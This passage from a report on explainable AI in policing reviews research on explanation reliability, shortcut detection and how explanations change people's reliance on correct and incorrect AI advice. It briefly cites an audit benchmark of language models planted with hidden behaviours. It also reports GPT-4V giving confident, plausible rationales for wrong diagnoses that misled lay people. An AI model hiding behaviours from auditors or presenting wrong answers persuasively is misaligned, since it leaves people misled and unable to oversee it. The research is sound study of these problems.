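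For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of an AI system's credit decisions. The participants generally understood what the explanations showed, but when asked for something an explanation did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct this. In an online study with 316 participants, a chatbot helped by telling people what the explanation could not show and then offering one that could. A police force might get some of the same benefit by noting beside the burglary ranking that it lists what the model uses, not what attracts burglars, although the study did not test anything that simple.

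### Accuracy does not guarantee a stable explanation

*Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020) gives some support to the idea that a police force can rely on a model's explanations once its accuracy is high enough. Liu and Udell used 25 public datasets and made their models less accurate by reducing the amount of training data. At each level they drew 200 random resamples, retrained the models and compared the rankings of important features. The rankings became more consistent as accuracy rose. But because they lowered accuracy by withholding data, their experiment cannot separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of sample size, and the burglary example suggests that sample size matters a great deal.

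*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) instead compared different methods on the same data. Feature rankings were unstable overall, and the more accurate methods did not give more stable ones. So more data seems to make rankings more stable, but choosing the model with the best test score may not. A police force can find out whether a ranking is stable only by having someone retrain the model several times and compare the rankings.

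### Why explanations of one output conflict

Both burglary models predict a break-in at a home on a corner plot with a tall hedge, a bus stop nearby, a recently burgled neighbour and no garage. The explanation of Model A lists the hedge as the main reason. The explanation of Model B lists the bus stop as the main reason and the hedge as lowering the predicted risk. Each explanation is faithful to its own model.

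The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes it as many different models fitting the same data about equally well, and reports that it occurs in many kinds of datasets. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that it is common where outcomes are noisy, as in predicting who will reoffend. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that similarly accurate models trained on identical data produced noticeably different heatmaps, and that the biggest source of variation tended to be the random numbers that set a network's starting parameters. A risk model could therefore give a different reason for flagging the same person if its developer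 had started the training from different random numbers.

Two methods can also disagree about a single model because they measure different things. One might measure how far each feature moves the predictions, and would rank the hedge first for Model A. Another might randomly shuffle a feature's values among new homes and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Shuffling the neighbours' break-ins reduces Model A's accuracy from 51% to 50%, but shuffling the hedges doesn't reduce it, because they never helped. The second method would therefore give the hedge no importance.

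Molnar and colleagues demonstrated the same conflict with 20 inputs of pure noise. SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among its inputs, showed which inputs the model was using. The shuffling method, applied to test data, showed that none of them mattered to its accuracy. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that feature importance covers several related questions, and that an analyst should decide which one to ask before choosing a method. A conflict between the two methods can be useful, because if a model relies heavily on a feature that adds nothing to its accuracy on new cases, it has probably learned noise.

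The analyst learns nothing useful about the model from other conflicts between explanations. Martens and colleagues point out that approximate versions of SHAP sample randomly, so two runs on the same model and case can produce explanations with different features.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes measuring this disagreement with a score for how far several models agree about the reasons for one output. When four models agreed strongly, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the four agreed weakly. The paper recommends giving an explanation as the official reason only when the score is high, and sending cases with low scores to a human reviewer. This seems a sensible safeguard for people who are entitled to an explanation. But agreement between models does not make an explanation true of the world. Several models trained on the 200 homes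 behind Model A might all attribute their outputs to hedges, because the pattern exists in that sample.

For data in tables, a force can avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. According to the Breiman paper, very simple models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, and Molnar and colleagues recommend trying the simple ones first. With a readable model, the force can see what the model does, but as the burglary points show, the model can still be wrong.

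### Explanations as a debugging tool

There is a good case, however, that poor models are the ones most worth explaining. They have more faults to find, and a developer looking for those faults needs a faithful explanation of the model, even if the model describes the world badly. Murdoch and colleagues say that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy when the purpose is an audit, for example of fairness.

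Zocholl and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a banana that a classifier labelled as a handgun. A heatmap marks the parts of the picture that a developer could investigate to find out why. They also compare heatmaps from a pistol detector before and after retraining. The old version had learned what they call a non-meaningful representation, and they present the new one as more robust. They argue that inspecting explanations makes such problems easier to spot, so that developers can improve the training data and retrain the model. However, they give no error rates for either version. They show only that the explanation changed, which is weaker evidence of improvement than a fall in the number of mistakes.

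The faults developers most want to find this way are shortcuts, where a model relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Zocholl and colleagues imagine a deepfake detector whose fake training images differ in size and format from the real ones. The detector could learn to recognise the format instead of the content.

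A shortcut can make a model look better than it is. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise happy speech. It scored 0.761 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers added coughs to the happy recordings only, the score rose to 0.943. A buyer comparing the two scores would have chosen the model that relied on coughs. So explanations may be most valuable for a model that does well on the developer's test set but would do badly in operation. A police force cannot recognise such a model from its advertised accuracy.

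### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

In demonstrations, the developer usually knows about the shortcut and checks whether a heatmap reveals it, whereas an auditor has to notice a fault without knowing what it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed the difference in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a model to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy. Heatmaps from all the methods tested correctly gave weight to the background.

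The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify animals. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second model's heatmap did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected models with other defects much more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

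Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested unknown shortcuts directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one category of the training images, which included X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as flawed if adding the planted signal to other images switched its answer to that category more than 85% of the time.

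Heatmaps could reveal the tag to somebody who knew to look for it, but they also gave false alarms. The researchers scored each heatmap from 0 to 1 on its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag. On X-rays of hands, the four heatmap methods had average scores of 0.65 to 0.81 for flawed models, and still 0.46 to 0.61 for models that ignored the tag. On dog photographs, the averages were 0.71 to 0.88 for flawed models and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag was hardly any evidence that the model was using it. No method reliably revealed the blur. Writing about policing, Zocholl and colleagues similarly say that an explanation showing meaningless features may reflect a fault in the model, the explanation method or both.

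The 2022 study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives their median ratings, where 5 means "definitely".

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
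|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because participants did not conclusively reject the flawed model. That is fair if the aim is to keep flawed models out of use. But the heatmaps and concept scores did lower the median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, while leaving the normal one at 4. That drop might be enough to prompt further tests in an organisation that required them. Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the flawed model, and that method can score only concepts that someone has already thought of.

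Later work has been more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and concluded that some may. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, still found shortcuts, particularly the more complex ones, hard to detect with standard explanation software. It describes methods that automate more of the expert's work, such as sorting thousands of heatmaps into groups so that a recurring oddity stands out.

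*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) calls the detection of shortcuts from explanations well established and describes fixing them as the open problem. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. An automated system that looked for recurring sounds in the explanations clearly identified three of the four. For the fourth, which was wind, it reported a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms. The system did much better than the unaided people in the 2022 study, though on a different task and with only four shortcuts to find.

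Testing a model is an alternative to explaining it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which AI agents try to uncover. Tools that helped the agents question a model from the outside did best overall, though tools for looking inside it helped with some models. A police force could test the imaginary deepfake detector from the outside by saving the same images in several formats and checking whether the answers change. The force wouldn't need to see inside the supplier's model, but someone would first have to suspect that the format matters, and a heatmap might raise that suspicion.

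Nearly all this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that uncover planted behaviours in language models may not work as well on behaviours that arise naturally. Similarly, explanations that reveal shortcuts such as hospital tags and coughs may not reveal those in a police dataset, which are probably more complex.

### How faithful an explanation has to be

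An unfaithful explanation could send a developer after the wrong fault. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues measured how faithful an explanation must be for people to understand a system. They showed 200 participants wavy line graphs and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. The classification depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Similar bumps elsewhere made the stretch hard to find, so participants needed a heatmap to locate it. The highlighted area overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Everyone had 20 practice rounds with feedback and then 20 test rounds without it.

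| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions of the AI's answer | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so an explanation that was 70% correct was almost useless. Lowering that to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% correct explanations was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern.

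Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect explanations. A developer's feeling that they understand a model after seeing a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that they do.

This experiment gave every group an explanation, so it cannot show whether a bad explanation is worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study of 1,150 people, some of whom trained with maps that highlighted whatever was visually striking in an image, regardless of what the classifier used. They were then worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who had received no explanation.

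The simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' experiment was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also a correct account of the task. A correct explanation of a weapon detector that mistakes bananas for handguns would be an incorrect account of how to identify weapons. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the two kinds of correctness separately to learn whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation depicts it accurately. The 2020 study of dog-breed models suggests that many would notice, and that some would recommend the model anyway.

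## What have experiments found when explained advice was right and when it was wrong?

To use the break-even formula, a police force needs to know how much an explanation helps people when the advice is right and how much it harms them when the advice is wrong. Researchers measure this by giving some people the advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, then comparing the two groups separately for correct and incorrect advice. Most of the experiments below come from medicine, where exam questions and confirmed diagnoses show who was right.

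### Medical students advised by GPT-4o

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students in Wuhan each worked through 15 cases, making 3,855 decisions in all. The paper calls these decisions diagnoses, although the students were choosing one drug out of five. In one case, the patient was a 68-year-old man who had previously had a heart attack and needed a drug to improve his cholesterol levels.

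Students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and divided the points again, under a payment rule that rewarded honest probabilities. About half also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning written by the model. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, while the students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test without help.

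The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Advice was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Because the advice was usually right, explanations had a net benefit of 3.3 points. The break-even accuracy, at which explanations help as much as they harm, is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. It ranges from 19% to 62% when calculated from the most and least favourable ends of the paper's 95% confidence intervals for the two effects.

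For this experiment, 44% is a better estimate of the break-even accuracy than the roughly 52% implied by the abstract of an earlier draft, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*. That abstract reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, but the draft's main table has 6.3 and 4.9, and the abstract of the 2025 version agrees with the table.

The 44% doesn't apply directly to police alerts. The students' scores are probabilities, and a fall from 14% to 9% on the correct drug may not change which drug a student would prescribe. The students also had five options, so a student who rejected wrong advice still had to find the right answer among the other four, whereas an officer who rejects a false alert has already made the right decision. An explanation that makes people less likely to reject bad advice could therefore do more harm in police work than it did among the students.

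The averages also conceal a large difference between students who had the right answer before seeing the advice and those who did not.

| Student's first answer | Advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who began with the right answer gained almost nothing from an explanation when the advice was right and lost 14 points when it was wrong. Explanations would help these students on balance only if the system were right more than 96% of the time, compared with 9% for students who began with the wrong answer. People don't know in advance which group they are in, but skilled people begin with the right answer more often. A system therefore has to be more accurate for its explanations to be worth showing to an expert than to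 a novice.

Khanna and colleagues found signs of this when they divided students by ability and confidence. Among able students who were unsure of themselves, explanations added 3.6 points when the advice was right and subtracted 12.4 when it was wrong, for a break-even accuracy of about 78%. The earlier draft lists a net gain of 1.0 point for this group, but the formula printed under its table gives a net loss of 0.7. Among weaker students who were sure of themselves, explanations added 14.9 points when the advice was right and subtracted 3.7 when it was wrong, for a break-even accuracy of 20%. The contrast is suggestive at best, because these subgroups are small and the three-way interaction between explanation, ability and confidence was not significant in a regression.

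### Did the students overrate the AI?

Khanna and colleagues attribute their results to students treating the explained advice as more accurate than it was. They estimated how accurate each student took the AI to be from how much the student's confidence changed after seeing its advice. Suppose a student gives a drug a 30% chance of being correct, and the AI then recommends it. An ideal reasoner who knows that the AI is right 73% of the time, and that its errors are spread evenly over the other drugs, should raise that to about 82%. A student who raises it to 95% is acting as if the AI were right about 92% of the time.

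On average, students who saw explanations acted as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. The paper's abstract highlights the first figure, which is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy. But students who saw no explanation also overrated the AI, acting as if it were 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong. The explanations therefore account for only about 4 of the 15 points.

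Some of the rest may not be an error. Students read in the instructions that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, which is compatible with 85%. The calculation is also valid only if the AI is equally reliable on every question, but a student who recognises an easy question has good reason to trust the advice more than usual. It is safer to conclude that explanations made students move further towards the AI's answer, by a similar amount whether that answer was right or wrong.

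The explanations also made students more certain of wrong answers. On a scale where 0.2 means no idea and 1 means complete certainty, their average certainty after wrong advice was 0.84 without an explanation and 0.89 with one.

Half the students saw a single recommended drug, and the other half saw the AI's top two with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues had expected the percentages to encourage caution. But when the advice was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points in the group that saw percentages and by 3.1 points in the other group, where the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that showing percentages increases the harm from explaining wrong advice.

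The scores themselves suggest a milder reading. After wrong advice, students gave the correct drug the following probabilities.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Top two with percentages | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the advice was wrong, students who saw percentages did better than those who didn't, with or without an explanation. The explanation removed much of that advantage, which is why its effect looks larger among students who saw them. An organisation worried about errors would still do better to show the percentages.

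### Explaining only when the AI is confident

Khanna and colleagues propose withholding explanations when the AI is unsure. In the earlier draft, they simulate explaining only outputs in which the AI has more than 85% confidence. These make up 45% of cases, and the AI is right in 91% of them. The simulated benefit is 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for explaining everything. In the 2025 version, the estimated benefit of this kind of policy is still about a third larger than that of explaining everything. They did not test the policy on people in either version.

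The experiment's own results make that advantage doubtful. If the AI is right on 91% of the confident cases and 73.4% of all cases, it must be right on about 59% of the rest. That is still above the 44% needed for explanations to help, so they should help there too. With the measured effects of +6.3 points when the AI is right and −4.9 when it is wrong, explaining only the confident cases would add 2.4 points, against 3.3 for explaining them all. Explaining only the confident cases would help more only if explanations work much better on those cases than they do on average, and neither version shows that they do.

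Withholding explanations makes more sense when the system's low-confidence outputs are right less often than the break-even accuracy, which could easily be the case for face recognition alerts.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had already tested a related idea on people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They used cases on which the AI and the people were about equally accurate, unlike the experiments described above in which the AI was far more accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

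Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. With only this information, people did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, while people with the AI's help were right 89% of the time. When they also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, they were right 88% of the time. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a human expert had written it.

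The small overall change came from effects in opposite directions. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found it easy to judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, and everyone learned after each answer whether it was correct. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI making obvious mistakes and came to rely on it less.

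Their adaptive explanation is the closest test of Khanna and colleagues' proposal. It explained only the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and also highlighted the best evidence for the alternative when the AI was unsure. People followed the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

The mix of cases may be one reason. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was confident about and on 18 of the other 25. People whom the counterargument made more sceptical of those other 25 recommendations would benefit only if they could tell the 7 wrong ones from the 18 correct ones.

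### Lay people and doctors judging skin photographs

The type of explanation also matters, and fluent text seems the most persuasive. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI system's help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the system was always right on 10 and wrong on 2, an accuracy of 83%.

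All participants saw the system's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, some saw similar photographs with the same label, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images. The table shows how much more or less accurate people were with help than without it. The last column compares each explanation with the prediction alone.

| Help | System right | System wrong | Break-even accuracy |
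|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | |
| With heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | 44% |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | 51% |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 58% |

The heatmap had so little effect that its break-even figure means almost nothing. When the system was wrong, the written explanation led to a significantly larger drop in accuracy than the prediction alone. At the system's actual accuracy, the written explanation still produced the largest overall improvement, 7.7 points against 4.8, although Xu and colleagues found no significant differences between the methods in final accuracy.

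A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V supplied reasons for whatever the classifier had decided. When the classifier mistook a mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole as asymmetrical, as a dermatologist would describe a cancer. The researchers found few invented features in the explanations. More often, the explanations cited features that were only partly present or hard to see, which an untrained person could hardly dispute. The researchers also acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

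The same team gave a harder task to 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the disease in each photograph without a list of options. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice hardly affected the doctors, whichever explanation came with it.

That conclusion needs a large qualification, because the doctors' first diagnosis, made without help, was correct only 11.5% of the time. There were very few correct diagnoses that bad advice could change. Bad advice could do much more harm in the melanoma task, where unaided participants were right about 70% of the time.

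Better evidence that training helps comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors and relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which announced the version published in *Nature Medicine*, describes the effect as fading sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

Written explanations did not improve doctors' accuracy beyond the prediction alone. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the text and by 25.8 with only the prediction, a difference that could be due to chance. The text did make the doctors' confidence better match whether they were right. The effect of explanations may also depend on timing. Xu and colleagues had some participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and others see it first. Among doctors who read written explanations, the share who were correct only when the AI was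 correct was 19 points higher when the suggestion came first. An officer responding to a face alert always sees the system's suggestion first.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial, of 111 novice medical students, that found a worse balance of benefit and harm. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation. If correct explanations really had no benefit, offering explanations would do slight harm even when the system was almost always right, so there would be no useful break-even accuracy. But a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

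### Explanations that did not add to errors

The strongest counterexample is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

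Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer and 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases in which the model's explanation was correct and the second is for cases in which it was incorrect.

| Form of advice | Followed when diagnosis was right | Followed when diagnosis was wrong |
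|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Five possibilities | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% |

The step-by-step argument did not noticeably increase the share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted, so on these figures it has no break-even accuracy.

The figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw only the brief answer as when they saw the reasoning too. They also accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound, which would be surprising if they were checking it. The evidence is clearer that the list of five possibilities made them accept many more wrong diagnoses.

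Some of the gain may also have come from more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step increased its correct diagnoses from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. A regression that allowed for this difference still favoured the step-by-step argument. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which the three forms were all right or all wrong, they found no significant benefit. The 30.4% acceptance rate is also based on only four wrong diagnoses. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists would have done better by copying it.

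An earlier hospital study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed when they saw predictions from a standard model or from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays.

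| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians did about 2 points better when the biased model's advice came with heatmaps, but the improvement was not statistically significant. This was disappointing for anyone who hoped that explanations would expose a bad model, because the biased model's heatmaps could highlight areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues also found that heatmaps had little effect in either direction.

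Two 2026 experiments mentioned earlier, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, also did not detect a difference between the effects of explaining correct and incorrect advice. These results are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem, because a more accurate AI gives researchers fewer wrong outputs to study, so they measure the harm less precisely than the benefit. Khanna and colleagues had 2,827 decisions with correct advice and 1,028 with incorrect advice, and their confidence interval for the harm was about twice as wide as the one for the benefit. A smaller experiment could easily miss a loss of 5 points after wrong advice.

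### Comparing systems of different accuracy

Few experiments have given people better and worse systems to test whether an explanation's effects stay the same, as the break-even figures above assume.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an experiment with software for detecting offensive tweets. Participants labelled 15 tweets, then labelled the same tweets again with the software's answers on screen. The software was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, depending on the group. Some groups also saw highlights on the words that had decided the answer, and others saw highlights on random words. After exclusions, 286 people remained, or about 32 in each of the nine groups.

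How much people said they trusted the software depended more on its accuracy than on its explanations. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Software accuracy | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Explanations never raised the rating. Random highlights lowered it for the 76% system, and either kind of highlight lowered it for the 97% system, perhaps because people expected the software to reason more like them. The researchers had made the 3% system by training the best one on reversed labels, so doing the opposite of what it recommended would have been right 97% of the time. Participants still rated it the least predictable.

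Participants' behaviour was different. The researchers measured the share of cases in which people switched to the software's label when their own was correct and the software's was wrong.

| Software accuracy | No highlights | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 6% | 36% | 17% |
| 76% | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| 3% | 9% | 7% | 7% |

Faithful highlights made people much more likely to accept an error from the best system, but had almost no effect with the other two systems. People who saw those highlights also reported less trust in the system than did people who saw none. A police force that surveyed its officers about trust could therefore miss a rise in overreliance.

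If this pattern is real, the harm from an explanation grows as a system improves, because people stop checking software that is nearly always right. The break-even formula would then overestimate the benefit of explaining very accurate systems. But the 36% comes from very few decisions, because the best system made at most about one error in each set of tweets, and only participants who had labelled that tweet correctly could be misled. Papenmeier and colleagues describe this measure as ambiguous and highly variable.

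Xu and colleagues compare their experiment on doctors diagnosing skin disease with an earlier one by Groh and colleagues. The AI system in the Xu experiment was 79% accurate, and the Groh experiment used two versions that were 84% and 47% accurate. The gap in doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed with the 79% and 84% systems but widened with the 47% one. An AI system's average accuracy may therefore not show which patients its errors affect most. This is evidence about the effect of bad advice, not the effect of explaining it.

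Other features of these experiments limit what a police force can infer from them. Bansal and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used the outputs of real models but picked the cases to fix the error rate. Participants in the melanoma study saw exactly two errors in 12 photographs, but an officer might see a dozen false alerts in a row, or approve correct matches for weeks before the first mistake. None of the medical experiments lasted long enough to show whether people learn from such a history. Several also used language models that have since been replaced by more accurate ones, which affects how often the advice is wrong and how convincing the explanation sounds.

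### How general the pattern is

Explanations do not reliably improve decisions on average. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Participants tended to be more accurate when they saw the AI's predictions, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence that explanations had a meaningful further effect. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of participants' accuracy. Participants had some ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, which explanations did not significantly change.

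The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to how the combination compared with the better of the two.

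The meta-analysis measured overall performance and did not separate correct from incorrect advice, so it cannot confirm that explanations generally help when advice is correct and harm when it is incorrect. Its results are still consistent with that pattern, because the gains and losses can cancel out when a system's accuracy is near break-even.

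## Why do explained errors persuade, and when do explanations expose them?

In several of these experiments, explaining a wrong answer made people more likely to accept it, partly because most explanations give people no way to check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

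### Reasons that nobody can check

In their main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a route through a large maze can take a long time, but anyone can follow a line and see whether it goes through a wall. A person with this explanation can quickly reject the bad answers and save their effort for the mazes the system got wrong.

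Suppose a risk tool rates a man as likely to reoffend and lists the factors that counted most, such as his age and his four previous arrests. Every item may be true, and the list may accurately show what produced the rating, but an officer cannot use it to find out whether the man will reoffend. Fok and Weld expect people to treat such a list as confirmation when it fits their views, and often to explain away the difference when it does not. Chance also affects whether someone reoffends, so two men with identical records may behave differently.

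Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In eight, people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation did better than either people or the AI alone. In three of those eight, people also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five, the explanation let people check the answer, for example by reading a passage from a trusted source that answered a quiz question. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations people could check, so the pattern fits their theory but doesn't really test it.

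If people can check the explanation, the system's accuracy matters much less. Fok and Weld imagine someone who can identify 80% of a set of images alone, and an AI system that is right only 10% of the time but explains itself so well that the person always knows when it is right. The person accepts the correct 10% and works out the rest unaided, for an expected accuracy of 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. In general, if the system is right in a share *a* of cases and the person alone in a share *s*, the expected accuracy is

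*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*,

which is never lower than *a* or *s*. Such an explanation has no break-even accuracy. It does have a cost in time, because at 10% accuracy the person must check and reject nine bad suggestions for every good one.

A number-plate reader could come close to this. If each alert showed a photograph of the plate beside the characters the software read, an officer could see at a glance whether the software had mistaken an 8 for a B. But the photograph would not show that the owner had recovered the stolen car last week and nobody had updated the database. The maze has a similar limit, because a line through a wall proves that the route is wrong but doesn't rule out another route.

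Heatmaps and lists of factors are harder to use as a check. Fok and Weld point out that an AI system may make a bad decision for a believable reason, in which case the explanation doesn't reveal the error. It may also be right for a bad reason. In the station example, the man the software matched by his glasses could still be the wanted man. If he is, an officer who dismisses the alert because of the heatmap lets him go. Even an officer who doesn't dismiss it still has to identify him without relying on the match.

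Adding more detail does not solve this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, with explanations. The added detail raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. People followed more of the advice without getting better at telling when it was wrong. The net gain was about 5 percentage points at 75% accuracy, but the same effects would do harm if the AI were right less than about 47% of the time.

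### Checking takes effort

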